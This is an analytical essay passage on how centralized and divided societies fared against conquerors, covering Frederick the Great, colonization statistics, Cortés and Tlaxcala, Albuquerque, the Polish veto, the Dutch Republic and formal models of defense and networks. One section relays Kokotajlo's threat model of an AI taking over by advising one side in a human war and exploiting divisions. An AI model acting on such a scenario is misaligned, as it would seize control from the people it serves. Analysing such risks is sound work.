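The advantage of capturing a working tax system is clearer in eighteenth-century accounts. During the Seven Years' War, Frederick the Great of Prussia occupied Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania. Gennaioli and Voth, citing the historian Franz Szabo, report that he extracted between 55 and 82 million thaler from them, enough to cover between a third and a half of what the war cost him. They add that occupiers in this period generally used the existing tax systems, at least at first. Frederick never controlled Saxony's elector, who had fled to Poland, but Saxon taxpayers still helped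 pay for the Prussian army.

Because of those revenues, losing the occupied lands hurt the defenders twice. An enemy who takes a well-run province deprives the defenders of its taxes and spends the money fighting them. In a society without such a tax system, he would have to plunder or build his own administration, and both are slow ways to raise an army's pay.

Saxony's loss was severe but temporary, since Frederick gave the country back at the peace of 1763. Machiavelli thought a state governed from one center would be easy to keep, but in this case the other great powers of Europe helped decide who kept which territory. Conquerors of isolated states, such as Pizarro, did not have to settle their claims with rival powers at a peace conference.

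Gennaioli and Voth report that Prussia more than doubled Silesia's tax revenue after seizing the province from Austria in 1740. Historians generally credit the increase to Prussia replacing private tax collectors with salaried officials and suppressing the Silesian Estates, the assembly that had represented regional interests. A captor with a strong administration can therefore profit even from a region that the defender had centralized poorly, provided he has a few years to reorganize it.

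### Were older states harder to colonize?

Paired cases can support almost any conclusion because it is easy to choose pairs that fit. The Inca state collapsed, but a Portuguese invasion of Morocco in 1578 ended with the deaths of the Portuguese king and 8,000 soldiers. Economists and political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing all the non-European countries for which they could find data.

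Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016), in *Who was colonized and when?*, find that Western European powers were less likely to colonize societies with longer histories of statehood, and that when they did colonize them, they did so later. The same was true of societies with longer histories of agriculture and more advanced technology in 1500. An earlier working version, Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein's *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, gives detailed estimates for 111 countries, 92 of which Western Europeans colonized between 1463 and 1937. Hariri reached a similar conclusion about statehood from a similar set of 111 countries.

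Hariri expects states to resist better, for reasons similar to the argument for centralized defense. A single ruler can respond decisively, and an invader finds fewer internal quarrels to exploit in a state. Separate tribes are tempted to leave the fighting to their neighbors, because a successful defense benefits them whether or not they fight.

Both studies measure state history with an index that Louis Putterman helped to create. For the territory of each modern country, the index scores every half-century on whether there was a government above the level of a tribe, whether that government was local or foreign, and how much of the territory it ruled. A half-century under a local government that ruled most of the territory gets the full score, while chiefdoms, foreign rule and partial control score lower. The researchers multiply the three scores, give recent periods more weight and use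 the total up to 1500, before Europeans had changed much. In Hariri's version, the United States scores 0 and China 0.91.

The table shows the differences associated with one standard deviation more state history, which is about a third of the 0-to-1 scale. Each range covers estimates made with different control variables.

| Study | Outcome | With one standard deviation more state history |
|---|---|---|
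| Ertan and colleagues (working version) | Odds that Western Europeans colonized the country | About half as high |
| Ertan and colleagues (working version) | Date of colonization, if it happened | About 40 years later |
| Hariri | Chance that Europeans colonized the country | 35 to 44 percentage points lower |
| Hariri | Length of colonial rule | About 65 to 90 years shorter |
| Hariri | Share of people today whose first language is European | 20 to 26 percentage points lower |

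These differences are large but shouldn't be read too literally. Hariri's method assumes that each step up the index has the same effect, so a country that moved from the American score to the Chinese one would see its chance of colonization fall by about 100 percentage points or more, which is impossible for most countries. The figure for the length of colonial rule covers all 111 countries, so it partly reflects those that had no colonial rule.

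The halved odds in the working version come from a comparison that accounts for geography and malaria but not agriculture or technology. When Ertan and colleagues include those two, the estimated effect of state history on the odds shrinks by about 40 percent, and its margin of error becomes wide enough to include zero. The effect on the date of colonization changes sign and is also indistinguishable from zero. How long people had farmed is then the best predictor of whether Europeans colonized a country, and technology in 1500 is the best predictor of when. These factors tend to occur together, so the data cannot separate their effects well. A society with a long-established state usually also had ploughs, writing, steel and perhaps firearms, and the steel and firearms may explain much of the resistance to colonization that the first comparison attributes to the state.

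Hariri's answer depends on an assumption that this result puts in doubt. To isolate the effect of states, he uses only the differences in state history predicted by when each region took up farming. This works if early farming affected colonization only by producing early states. If it also gave people better weapons, his estimate of the effect of states includes the effect of the weapons. In a separate check, he controls for the date of farming, disease, distance, natural resources and population density. Adding state history still raises the share of variation in colonization that the model explains from 26 to 35 percent. That supports an independent role for states, but the check includes no direct measure of technology, and the working version of Ertan and colleagues' paper gives a reason to add one.

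### A long history is not the same as a strong center

A more basic limitation of the index as a test of centralization is that its three questions don't cover how a government divided power internally. Both of Machiavelli's types, the sultan with his servants and the king with his barons, could earn full marks in every half-century, as could a stable federation. Hariri argues that having a state at all implies more concentrated authority than having many independent tribes, and that seems right. But the comparison is then between states and stateless societies, which is much less useful for judging whether a state should give more power to its capital.

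The index also adds up centuries of government, and people who have long lived under one government may come to share a language, an identity and a habit of fighting together. Hariri counts this as an advantage of the measure, because colonizers exploited internal divisions. He quotes a historian of Ethiopia who credits its independence to political cohesion. India fits this pattern less well. It had ancient states but no unified, centrally controlled apparatus, even under the Mughals, and European merchants had more freedom to act there than in China or Japan. These cases suggest that cohesion and a working government protected societies in combination, and the Incas had a working government but not much cohesion.

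Population density also confounds the comparison. Across 107 countries, Hariri finds a correlation of 0.57 between early state history and population density in 1500. Denser populations had more soldiers for defense and left less empty land for settlers, regardless of how they were governed.

"Colonized" is also a much narrower term than "conquered". In the working version of their paper, Ertan and colleagues count only colonization by the overseas empires of Western Europe. Of the 19 countries they treat as never colonized, seven are in Central Asia and the Caucasus and spent long periods under Russian rule, and two more, South Korea and Taiwan, were Japanese colonies. The results are similar when the former Soviet countries are dropped. Even so, the analysis can show only that old states resisted Europeans who came by sea, not that they resisted conquest in general.

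China is the most important example. It had one of the longest state histories in the world, and neither study counts it as a European colony. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay, economists who study the effects of British rule in India, note this coding but describe colonization in China as later and lighter than in India. The Manchus, a far smaller people from beyond the northeastern frontier, seized Beijing in 1644, long before the British took Hong Kong. They kept the existing bureaucracy and examinations and ruled through them until 1912. Machiavelli would have predicted such long foreign rule through a captured administration, but the colonization data do not include it.

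### How much was lost, and for how long

When Europeans did colonize an old state, they were more likely to rule through the institutions they found there. Hariri estimates that among former colonies, one standard deviation more state history goes with 21 to 33 percentage points more indirect rule, measured by the share of court cases that went to traditional courts. But he had court figures for only 33 British colonies and predicted the rest from how many Europeans had settled in each, so for most countries this result partly repeats the finding about settlement.

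His explanation is nearly the same as the argument against centralization. An old state's administration was worth capturing because colonizers could use it more easily than they could destroy it and start over, so they kept it running. They also often strengthened the authority of the local rulers they worked through, so a sultan or king could lose his independence and become more powerful over his own subjects.

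But peoples without states generally did not keep more, even though they had less to capture. Ertan and colleagues point out that lands with little or no farming, such as Australia, Canada and Argentina, had plenty of open space for settlers, whereas Egypt and India did not. In the settler countries, the people who eventually gained independence were often the colonizers' descendants, so the colonization was never really reversed. Egyptians and Indians lost control of their governments and later got it back, but many Aboriginal Australians and Native Americans lost their land for good, and disease and violence killed a large share of them.

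Whether centralized states lose more therefore depends on what the conqueror wanted. If he wanted taxes and labor, he could get them quickly through a central administration, but it also gave him a reason to keep the society intact. A conqueror who wanted the land itself had no use for the administration or the people, so having no center to capture did not protect a decentralized society.

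## Can a divided society be taken piece by piece?

The English Crown needed centuries to conquer Wales and Ireland, partly because it had to beat or buy off so many separate rulers. But division can also help an attacker, who may never have to face all the rulers together. He can ally with some against others, defeat them in turn, or pay one of them to stop the rest from acting. He might end up ruling the whole country without ever capturing a working government.

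### A nearer enemy

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, the strongest power there was the Aztec Triple Alliance. It took tribute from hundreds of city-states, most of which kept their own rulers. Hennessy counted the Aztecs among the centralized empires that fell quickly, but their society was divided below the top, and many of its members resented the tribute. Tlaxcala, a confederation of four main towns, had stayed independent though Aztec territory surrounded it.

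The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first. According to Ross Hassig, a historian of Aztec warfare, their rulers then ordered their general, Xicotencatl, to stop. He refused, and after the fourth demand the rulers told the army not to obey him. He gave in after the troops of one Tlaxcalan province and of a neighboring town withdrew. The rulers' decision was reasonable from their position, because the Aztecs had threatened them for generations, while the Spaniards were few and looked like useful auxiliaries.

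The alliance saved Cortés when his attempt at capture failed. He had taken the Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, and governed through him for months, much as Pizarro later did with Atahualpa. But after the Spaniards massacred nobles at a festival in 1520, the city rebelled, chose a new ruler and drove them out, inflicting heavy losses. They fled to Tlaxcala, where Xicotencatl opposed renewing the alliance and the rulers again overruled him.

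By the final siege in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, on the estimates Kokotajlo gives, between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Some of these allies came from Texcoco, one of the three ruling cities of the Triple Alliance. A prince there had joined the Spaniards after losing a dispute over the throne.

The war that toppled the Aztec Empire was to a great extent one group of Mesoamerican cities fighting another, with a small foreign contingent on one side. A 2021 blog post from Oxford University Press endorses the historian Matthew Restall's view that the story of 500 Spaniards toppling the empire is a myth, because it leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican fighters, guides and translators. The myth comes largely from Spanish accounts, which the archaeologist David Carballo describes in Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* as "Spanish men aggrandizing their own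 story".

The Spaniards still ended up in charge. More of them kept arriving, and the allies had destroyed the only local power that might have stopped them. Tlaxcala lost its independence to the Spanish crown, but it did better than most. Charles V granted it the title of a city in 1535, and its nobles kept local offices and some privileges for generations.

### One port at a time

An attacker who cannot find allies can still gain a great deal by fighting his opponents separately. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published a simple model of this during the First World War. He assumed that every fighter on each side can fire at the other side, so that each army loses men at a rate proportional to the size of the opposing army. If an army of A men then destroys an army of B equally good men, the number of survivors is

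√(A² − B²)

Suppose 1,000 attackers face ten cities with 300 soldiers each. If the cities combine, their 3,000 soldiers destroy the attackers and lose only about 170. If the attackers fight the cities one at a time, they beat all ten and still have about 316 soldiers left, despite being outnumbered three to one overall. This model leaves out walls, retreat and reinforcements, but it shows how much an attacker can gain when the cities don't help each other.

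Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean from 1509 to 1515, fought in roughly this way. He wanted to control the ocean's trade by holding a few strategic ports, but usually had only about a thousand European soldiers. His ships could bring nearly all of them to one port, while the rulers of the other ports stayed home.

In early 1510 Albuquerque took Goa, on India's west coast, from the sultanate of Bijapur. An army from Bijapur drove him out within months, but he retook the city in November, after the sultan's main force had left. Timoji, a local sea captain, had recommended attacking Goa and supplied men. Bijapur's great rival, Vijayanagara, had no reason to help defend the city, since both states imported their war horses through it and Albuquerque could offer to sell to either. In 1511 he took Malacca, which controlled the strait between the Indian Ocean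 and the China Sea. The city's foreign merchants were divided. Gujaratis backed the sultan, while Chinese traders who had quarreled with him lent the Portuguese boats.

The region did produce one serious coalition. In 1509, shortly before Albuquerque took command, a fleet from Egypt joined ships from Calicut and the Gujarati port of Diu. Diu's governor, Malik Ayyaz, didn't want either the Portuguese or the Egyptians to dominate his harbor, so he negotiated secretly with the Portuguese and held back from the fight. The Portuguese destroyed the fleet. Large inland states mostly stayed out of these wars because they relied on land taxes, and losing a port seldom threatened their survival.

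Division was only part of the explanation. Portuguese warships were stronger than almost anything else in those waters, and without them Albuquerque could not have chosen where to fight. Kokotajlo, who relied on Wikipedia for this history, says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but he failed at Aden that year and did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Even so, a few thousand Portuguese gained a hold on trade among societies with many times their wealth and population.

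### Paying for a single no

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth had a central assembly, the Sejm, but any deputy could stop it. This right, the *liberum veto*, grew out of a custom of deciding by consensus. In 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński objected to extending the session, and the Sejm accepted that his objection ended it. From then on, one deputy could dissolve a session and void everything it had passed, including laws he had no objection to.

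The nobles valued the veto because they feared a king would make himself absolute. In this narrow sense it worked, since no Polish king did. But the veto also made it very cheap for outsiders to obstruct the assembly. Suppose an assembly has 150 deputies and each has a 2 percent chance of being willing to take a bribe. The chance that at least one is willing is about 95 percent. If the assembly decided by majority, a foreign power would need to bribe about half of it.

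Neighboring governments understood this, and Prussian money helped to obstruct the Sejm of 1744, which was considering a larger army. Only one Sejm passed any legislation during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763. The Commonwealth's army had a legal limit of 24,000 men, set in 1717 under Russian pressure, and was often smaller. Prussia, with far fewer people, had about 80,000 soldiers by 1740. The collapse in relative revenue that Gennaioli and Voth report had other causes, including devastating wars in the seventeenth century, but a Sejm that could not vote new taxes could not reverse it.

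Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty to keep the Polish constitution as it was. When reformers tried to limit the veto in the 1760s, the Russian ambassador had leading opponents arrested and made the Sejm accept the veto as a permanent law under Russian guarantee. Russia, Prussia and Austria took nearly a third of the country's territory in 1772. They wanted the Sejm to ratify the loss, which a veto could have blocked, so their Polish allies called the assembly under a special procedure that allowed majority votes.

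The Commonwealth finally abolished the veto in its constitution of May 3, 1791. A group of magnates who opposed the reform asked Russia for help, and a Russian army invaded in 1792. Two more partitions, in 1793 and 1795, ended the state. In this last stage, Russia allied with one part of the society against the rest, as Cortés had done.

### Precedents for an AI takeover

In his essay, Kokotajlo stresses that Pizarro, Cortés and Albuquerque each had at most a moderate advantage in technology and cunning. He infers that an AI might also take over without fantastic new weapons. The takeover might look like a war between people in which one side takes advice from an AI that ends up in control.

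Kokotajlo lists "being disunited" among the handicaps that did not prevent the conquerors from succeeding. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of their conquest. In Kokotajlo's account, the invaders also exploited their victims' divisions, and he calls Albuquerque's local allies "crucial". He asks why no local ruler managed to exploit the Spaniards' divisions in the same way, and answers that the Spaniards were presumably united in the ways that mattered. That seems right, because rival conquistadors would kill each other over who governed a province, but very few of them would have helped the Aztecs or Incas expel Spain.

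Readers of the essay objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Matthew Barnett argued that epidemics wrecked American societies' chains of command. He added that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that Albuquerque had no help from disease, and that even a 90 percent loss of population would have left Cortés and Pizarro hugely outnumbered. Barnett thought this missed the point, since a society that loses most of its people may stop functioning altogether. Kokotajlo added his caveat about disarray in response to such objections, but withdrew it after reading three histories.

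In a follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he checked his guesses against a long nineteenth-century history. He noted that Cortés had controlled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and that the disease also killed many Tlaxcalans. He put Cortés's chance of winning without smallpox above 10 percent and possibly above 50. This is a personal estimate based on one old book, but the timing supports the narrower point that Cortés found allies and seized Moctezuma before the epidemic.

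Kokotajlo's choice of cases is harder to defend. He denies picking only successes, arguing that the Aztecs and Incas had the two largest empires in the Americas and that there was no second Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He also says that the conquistadors did not have many failed attempts, but they had several. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. The Mapuche held off the Spaniards for centuries, and the Portuguese seized nothing comparable in China or Japan. Kokotajlo's cases show that such conquests are possible, which is all he claims in parts of his argument, but they are weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

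One critic in the follow-up discussion, like Hariri, attributed the conquests to local allies and young, unpopular empires, and added that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who "were already more fragmented and therefore more resilient". Fragmentation does seem to have slowed the conquest of the Maya, whose last independent kingdom held out until 1697, but it also gave the Spaniards allies. In the Guatemalan highlands in 1524, the Kaqchikel Maya helped them defeat the K'iche' Maya, then rebelled against Spanish demands and lost.

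Kokotajlo accepted most of the critic's facts but still called the result a conquest. He thinks the key factor is how long the victims have before resistance becomes hopeless. He imagines an American in 1492 hearing of strangers across the sea and wondering whether there will be time to study them, copy their weapons and unite "our various quarreling principalities". He thinks events moved too quickly for that. Division is therefore more dangerous the faster the attacker moves, because rivals have less time to settle their differences.

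We risk attributing too much to division. Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists it alongside the conquistadors' boldness, firepower and horses, and we cannot remove one factor from any of these cases to see what would have happened.

### Why neighbors don't help

The parts of a divided society may fail to unite even when each is acting sensibly. Economists call this a *collective-action problem*, in which everyone would gain if all contributed, but each does better by letting the others contribute.

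Suppose ten equally rich cities share a fleet, and each coin spent on it prevents three coins of losses, spread evenly among the cities. Together the cities gain two coins for every coin spent, but the city that pays gets back only 0.3 of a coin, so it prefers to *free-ride* by letting the others pay. If all ten cities do this, nobody funds the fleet.

The temptation to make a separate peace works differently, because a city may be willing to fight but doubt that the others will. Suppose it keeps everything if the whole league resists, loses everything if it resists alone, and keeps half if it makes terms with the attacker. It should then fight only if it thinks the others are more likely than not to resist. An attacker can lower that estimate by making generous offers, or just by spreading a rumor that another city has accepted one. He also doesn't have to keep the terms once the other cities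 have fallen.

The two problems need different remedies. A city that wants to free-ride must either face a penalty for not contributing or have so much at stake that it contributes anyway. A city that fears abandonment needs evidence that the others will fight, such as their troops already stationed on its walls.

### How the Dutch provinces held together

The revolt of the Netherlands against Philip II of Spain shows both outcomes. In 1576 nearly all the provinces joined forces against his unpaid and mutinous army. The alliance split over religion, and in 1579 several southern provinces made a separate peace with him. This gave his commander, the Duke of Parma, a secure base from which to attack the rest. Parma retook the rebel towns of Flanders and Brabant largely one by one, and Ghent, Brussels and Antwerp surrendered in 1584 and 1585.

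The northern provinces had promised in the 1579 Union of Utrecht to defend one another as if they were a single province, to contribute to a common defense, and to make no separate treaties with outsiders. Each kept its own laws and government. When an assassin killed their leader, William of Orange, in 1584, the provincial governments went on collecting taxes and paying soldiers. Spain formally accepted their independence in 1648.

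A treaty alone could not have stopped free-riding, and the smaller provinces often paid late. But the rich province of Holland carried about 58 percent of the common budget, and a member that large has much less reason to free-ride. In the shared fleet example, a city with 58 percent of the league's wealth and a proportional share of its losses would get back 1.74 coins for each coin it spent, so it would pay even if nobody else did. Rivers and floodable land, which slowed Spanish armies, also helped, as did Spain's expensive wars elsewhere.

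The Dutch also had a version of the Polish veto. War, peace and new taxes were supposed to need the agreement of all seven provinces. But a refusal did not dissolve the assembly or cancel its other decisions, and Holland could often persuade the others or pay in advance. The provinces sometimes ignored the rule, as when they made peace with Spain in 1648 over Zeeland's objections. An outsider could still exploit the veto. In the winter of 1683–84, Amsterdam, in touch with the French ambassador, blocked a plan to raise 16,000 more troops against France.

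The same independence protected the Republic from its own commanders. In 1650 the stadtholder William II, who led the army and wanted to break Holland's opposition to him, sent troops to seize Amsterdam by surprise. Some lost their way in the dark, and the city closed its gates after a passing courier warned it. William still forced Amsterdam to make concessions, but he died a few months later, and most of the provinces left his office empty for more than twenty years.

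In 1672 the French and their allies overran three of the Dutch Republic's seven provinces in about a month. Holland opened its dikes and flooded the land in front of its cities, which stopped the invaders long enough for the Republic to rebuild its army and find allies. By 1674 the French had left, and the lost provinces rejoined the union. Holland could keep fighting after its neighbors fell, and it fought to recover them. Tlaxcala and the Indian Ocean ports had been just as free to refuse an invader's demands, but they had no such commitment to their neighbors.

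## Which kinds of threat favor one center, and which favor many?

Poland had hostile neighbors on three sides, but every major invasion of China before 1800 came from the north. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue that such differences in the direction of threats help explain why a single government ruled China for a total of 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800, while after Rome fell nobody reunited Europe for more than a few decades. Their model compares one large state with two smaller ones facing the same outside enemy. The better arrangement depends on how many directions the enemy comes from and how much strength an army loses over distance.

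### An enemy at one end of the line, or at both

The model treats a continent as a line from 0 to 1, with people spread evenly along it. An enemy of strength Δ arrives at one end or at both. He weakens as he moves inland, so at distance t from the frontier his strength is

Δ − αt

until it reaches zero. A ruler chooses where to put his capital and builds an army of strength M, which is strongest at the capital. At distance t from the capital, its strength is

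M − βt²

where β measures how badly force travels. Because the distance is squared, an army loses four times as much strength when it fights twice as far from home. Supplies were one reason for this. The eleventh-century Chinese scholar Shen Kuo calculated that a soldier needed one porter to march for 18 days but three porters to march for 31.

An army of strength M costs θM², so doubling its strength quadruples its cost. The army stops the enemy at the first point where it is at least as strong as the enemy, and everyone behind that point is safe. If the share of people who are safe falls below δ, the population revolts. The ruler wants to keep as much tax money as possible, so he builds the smallest army that prevents a revolt.

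Suppose α = 1, β = 1, Δ = 0.6 and δ = 0.8. Without an army to stop it, an enemy from one side would harm 60 percent of the people. The ruler can abandon only 20 percent, so he must stop the enemy at 0.2, where its strength has fallen to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. He does this most cheaply by putting the capital at 0.2, so that the army loses no strength to distance. He then needs M = 0.40, which costs 0.16θ.

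If enemies come from both ends, he can abandon only 10 percent at each end and must hold two lines, at 0.1 and 0.9. Each enemy's strength there is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The capital is now best placed in the middle, 0.4 from each line, and the army loses 1 × 0.4² = 0.16 in strength over that distance. He therefore needs M = 0.5 + 0.16 = 0.66, which costs about 0.44θ. If the army lost no strength over distance (β = 0), he would need only M = 0.50, at a cost of 0.25θ. In this example, most of the cost of the second front comes from distance.

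### One state or two

If two equal states divide the same continent, the border lies where their armies are equally strong. A state that lets its army shrink therefore loses land and taxpayers to the other. Ko and colleagues study the case where both build equally large armies.

Against a one-sided threat, the exposed state must still stop the enemy at 0.2, which takes M = 0.40, but it collects only half the continent's taxes. The sheltered state also pays for an army. The table gives the continent's total military spending. The figures for two states are minimums, because competition over the border may lead them to arm more heavily or move their capitals away from the best defensive positions.

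| | One-sided threat | Two-sided, β = 0 | Two-sided, β = 1 | Two-sided, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 0.16θ | 0.25θ | 0.44θ | 0.67θ |
| Two states, at least | 0.32θ | 0.50θ | 0.50θ | 0.50θ |

Ko and colleagues prove that a single state is more resilient to a one-sided threat than two states dividing the same territory, where "resilient" means able to pay for defense and still have money left. Their proof is that a single ruler could choose the same capital and army as the exposed state, and he would also collect taxes from the other half of the territory.

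A threat from several directions is not enough on its own to favor many centers. Ko and colleagues find that several states are more resilient to a two-sided threat if it is serious and force weakens enough with distance. In the example, one state still pays less than two at β = 1, and two can pay less only if β exceeds about 1.3. They expect that β was large before modern transport, but they don't estimate it.

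Another advantage of competing states, Ko and colleagues find, is that they protect at least as much territory as an empire does. Suppose β = 1, the continent's tax revenue equals θ, and a somewhat weaker enemy, with Δ = 0.4, threatens both ends. Two rival states would each build an army of about 0.40 just to hold their common border. Together they would spend about 0.31θ, and their armies would also protect 94 percent of the people from outsiders. An empire would spend 0.21θ and protect only the 80 percent it had to.

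The two states get this extra protection without cooperating, but if they had no outside enemy, their armies would be pure waste. A league like the Dutch union, which the model does not include, might cost less than rivalry and still have armies near both frontiers.

### Nomads and Chinese unity

Ko and colleagues tested the first result with data on 203 decades of Chinese history between 220 BC and AD 1839. For each decade, they recorded whether one regime ruled all of China and how often nomads from the northern steppe attacked the Central Plain, the old farming heartland along the Yellow River. China was united in 59 percent of the decades, and the nomads attacked an average of 2.5 times per decade.

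Each extra nomadic attack was associated with a 1.2 percentage point lower chance that China was unified in the same decade and a 2.0 point higher chance in the next. Because unity tended to last, these small differences build up, and in the long run each extra attack per decade is associated with a 6.3 point higher probability of unification. A second method, which allows for the possibility that nomads attacked more when China was divided, gives 8.3 points. A third, which uses droughts and floods to isolate the effect of the attacks, gives 20.4 points, but Ko and colleagues advise caution about this estimate because bad weather could have affected Chinese unity in other ways.

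When they add control variables, the separate coefficients stay similar but the long-run figure changes, although they describe the results as stable. With controls for climate, a time trend and three periods when nomads ruled the Central Plain, the long-run figure is about 3.7 points. It falls to about 1.6 when they also control for whether a nomadic empire dominated the steppe. This last figure probably understates the effect of the threat, because the presence of a steppe empire is itself associated with a 10-point higher chance of unity.

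The data are also limited as evidence about defense, because they count China as united whenever it had one regime, whoever ran it. The Manchus ruled all of China after conquering it in the seventeenth century, so one of the worst failures of Chinese defense appears in the data mostly as unity. The regressions support the claim that a threat from one direction encouraged unification, but they don't show whether a united China was better at keeping the nomads out.

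Ko and colleagues could not run the same test for Europe, because data on the number of European states are available only at 100-year intervals. They point instead to Charlemagne's empire, built around 800, which declined as his successors struggled with Vikings from the north, Magyars from the east and Muslims from the south. Later, when the Ottomans became a sustained threat from one direction, states in eastern Europe fought one another less and consolidated to some extent.

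The Byzantine Empire fits the model less neatly, because it survived for centuries with enemies to the north and east. Ko and colleagues reply that it was a truly large empire only until the seventh century, when attacks on both fronts nearly destroyed it, and that the smaller state that remained gave much of its military authority to its provinces. This answer is reasonable, but the empire was also very good at bribing its enemies and setting them against one another, and the model doesn't include diplomacy. The model also can't explain why the number of European states kept rising after 1100, when the outside threats had eased. For that, Ko and colleagues rely on other people's explanations, such as the power of the Catholic Church and the independence of rich cities.

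### Cheap protection and large disasters

An empire without rivals can be lightly armed and lightly taxed. In 1750 China collected the equivalent of 11.8 grams of silver per person in tax, while the average across nine European states was 58.0 grams. This is compatible with Gennaioli and Voth's view that rulers facing nomads had little reason to build a heavy tax system. China could still raise more in total than any one of those states because it had so many people.

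When the defense of such an empire failed, the loss of life could be terrible. China's population fell by roughly a third between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest. Ko and colleagues count five wars before 1750 that killed more than five million people in China, and two in Europe, though they call all such figures highly speculative. They argue that Europe's many states made it more robust, because an invasion or collapse in one place rarely brought down the rest. After the fall of Rome, Europe's population dropped across the whole continent only once, because of the Black Death, which crossed borders easily.

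So a single center could cost less to defend against an ordinary attack from one direction and still be the worse choice for a society that mainly wants to avoid a rare catastrophe. The model's test of resilience doesn't account for this preference, because it is based only on whether a government can pay its bills.

### A capital that no one can seize

Nobody in the model ever seizes the capital and turns its army on its own people. This is the model's most important omission for the tradeoff between defense and capture. The enemy harms more people the further he gets before the army stops him, but he never gains the ruler's taxes or soldiers.

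This omission is especially serious because, in the model, the best place for the capital is near the dangerous frontier. Chinese rulers often put it there. Changan or Beijing, both in the north, was the capital for about 84 percent of the years when China was united. Beijing's position let emperors keep direct control of the large northern army, but also put the court close to the Manchus, who eventually captured the city. A full account would weigh the risk of capture against the savings from such a location.

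Ko and colleagues consider a related danger in an appendix. They let the ruler station extra armies around the country, provided that none is stronger than the force the central army could bring against it, because the commander of a stronger army might break away or take the throne. In the two-sided example above, armies halfway between the capital and each defensive line would reduce the central army the ruler needs from M = 0.66 to 0.58. Ko and colleagues assume these extra armies cost nothing, perhaps because the soldiers grow their own food. The emperor Xuanzong let his frontier armies become too strong, and in 755 his most powerful frontier general, An Lushan, rebelled.

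The appendix therefore treats usurpation as a limit on how far a ruler can spread his forces. It doesn't include a calculation of what a usurper would gain, or address whether the ruler should make the center less valuable.

### An adversary who chooses where to strike

Steppe nomads could choose when to attack, but geography largely fixed the direction. A more calculating attacker studies the whole defense and picks the target whose loss would do the most damage. *Attack, defence and contagion in networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014) analyzes this kind of attacker, using a model that includes something close to capture.

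A designer decides which *nodes* (cities, offices or computers, for example) to link and how to divide his units of defense among them. The adversary sees both choices before he places his units of attack. An undefended node falls as soon as he attacks it, and from there he can move along the links and take other undefended nodes. When attack meets defense, the side with more units is more likely to win. The probability follows the same formula as in Gennaioli and Voth's model of war, with an exponent γ that measures how much numbers matter. The loser's units disappear, but the winner's can fight again elsewhere.

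Goyal and Vigier also assume that the value of a connected group grows faster than its size. If a group of x nodes is worth x², for example, ten connected nodes are worth 100, while two separate groups of five are worth 50 in total. Without this assumption there would be little reason to link the nodes, since links let an attack spread.

Their main result favors a *star*, a network in which each outer node links only to a central hub, with all the defense at the hub. In the working-paper version, *Attack, Defense and Contagion in Networks*, the adversary responds by first taking undefended outer nodes and then using the forces that won there in a concentrated attack on the hub.

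*Conflict and Networks* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier, 2015) shows why a second hub doesn't help. Its example has 12 nodes, four units of defense and four of attack, with γ = 1. In the star network, the adversary captures four outer nodes and then attacks the hub with an even chance of success. The defender keeps eight nodes if the hub holds and loses all 12 if it falls.

In the alternative network, two linked hubs have two units of defense each, and the adversary attacks both. There is a one in four chance that both hold and a one in four chance that both fall. In the other half of cases, one hub falls, and the attackers who took it then attack the other, again with an even chance of success. The probability of losing everything is again one half, but the designer sometimes keeps only four nodes instead of eight.

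The next table adds a third design, two unlinked stars, under the same rules. Each star has six nodes and two units of defense, and the adversary again does best by dividing his forces equally. The last column assumes that a group of x nodes is worth x².

| Design | Chance of losing everything | Average number of survivors | Average value of what survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 in 2 | 4 | 32 |
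| Two linked hubs | 1 in 2 | 3 | 20 |
| Two separate stars | 1 in 4 | 4 | 16 |

Two linked hubs are worse than a single one because an attacker who wins the first can use the same forces against the second. Cutting the link halves the risk of total loss and raises the average number of survivors from three to four, which matches the single star. The separate stars have the lowest value only because connection counts for so much in the model. A society that cared more about some part surviving than about the benefits of connection would prefer them.

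### When a defended hub is the wrong design

The theorem compares the star only with other connected networks. It also requires many nodes and an attack budget that is a whole multiple of the defense budget, so the attacker's budget is never smaller than the defender's. Within those limits, it holds for any γ and any value function that rises faster than size. For some of these functions, including x², it shows only that the star is very close to the best design when the network is large. Goyal and Vigier find other conditions under which networks with several hubs, or several separate parts, are best.

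*Robust Networks*, an early version of the model, is more specific about two of the exceptions. A designer with no defenses should split the network into separate groups of equal size, with more and smaller groups as the attacker gets stronger. If both sides have large budgets relative to the number of nodes, a dense network with its defenses spread out works better than a star.

The answer can also change when an attack destroys its target without spreading. Dziubiński and colleagues describe a model in which the attacker can remove a fixed number of nodes, defense always works, and the designer needs the surviving nodes to stay connected. Suppose there are ten nodes and the attacker can remove any two undefended ones. A star needs nine links and a defended hub. The designer could instead defend no nodes and build 15 links, three at each node, arranged so that removing any two nodes leaves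 the rest connected. The second design is cheaper if defending a hub costs more than six links. Redundant links are therefore an alternative to a strong center in this setting, but they would be dangerous against an attack that spreads along them.

In *Strategic network disruption and defence*, Hoyer and De Jaegher (2016) likewise find that when links take few resources to build, the best network is one in which all nodes have similar positions. When links take many resources, the best design depends on what the attacker destroys. If he cuts links, the designer should build a star. If he removes nodes, the designer should leave some nodes out and build a stronger network from the rest.

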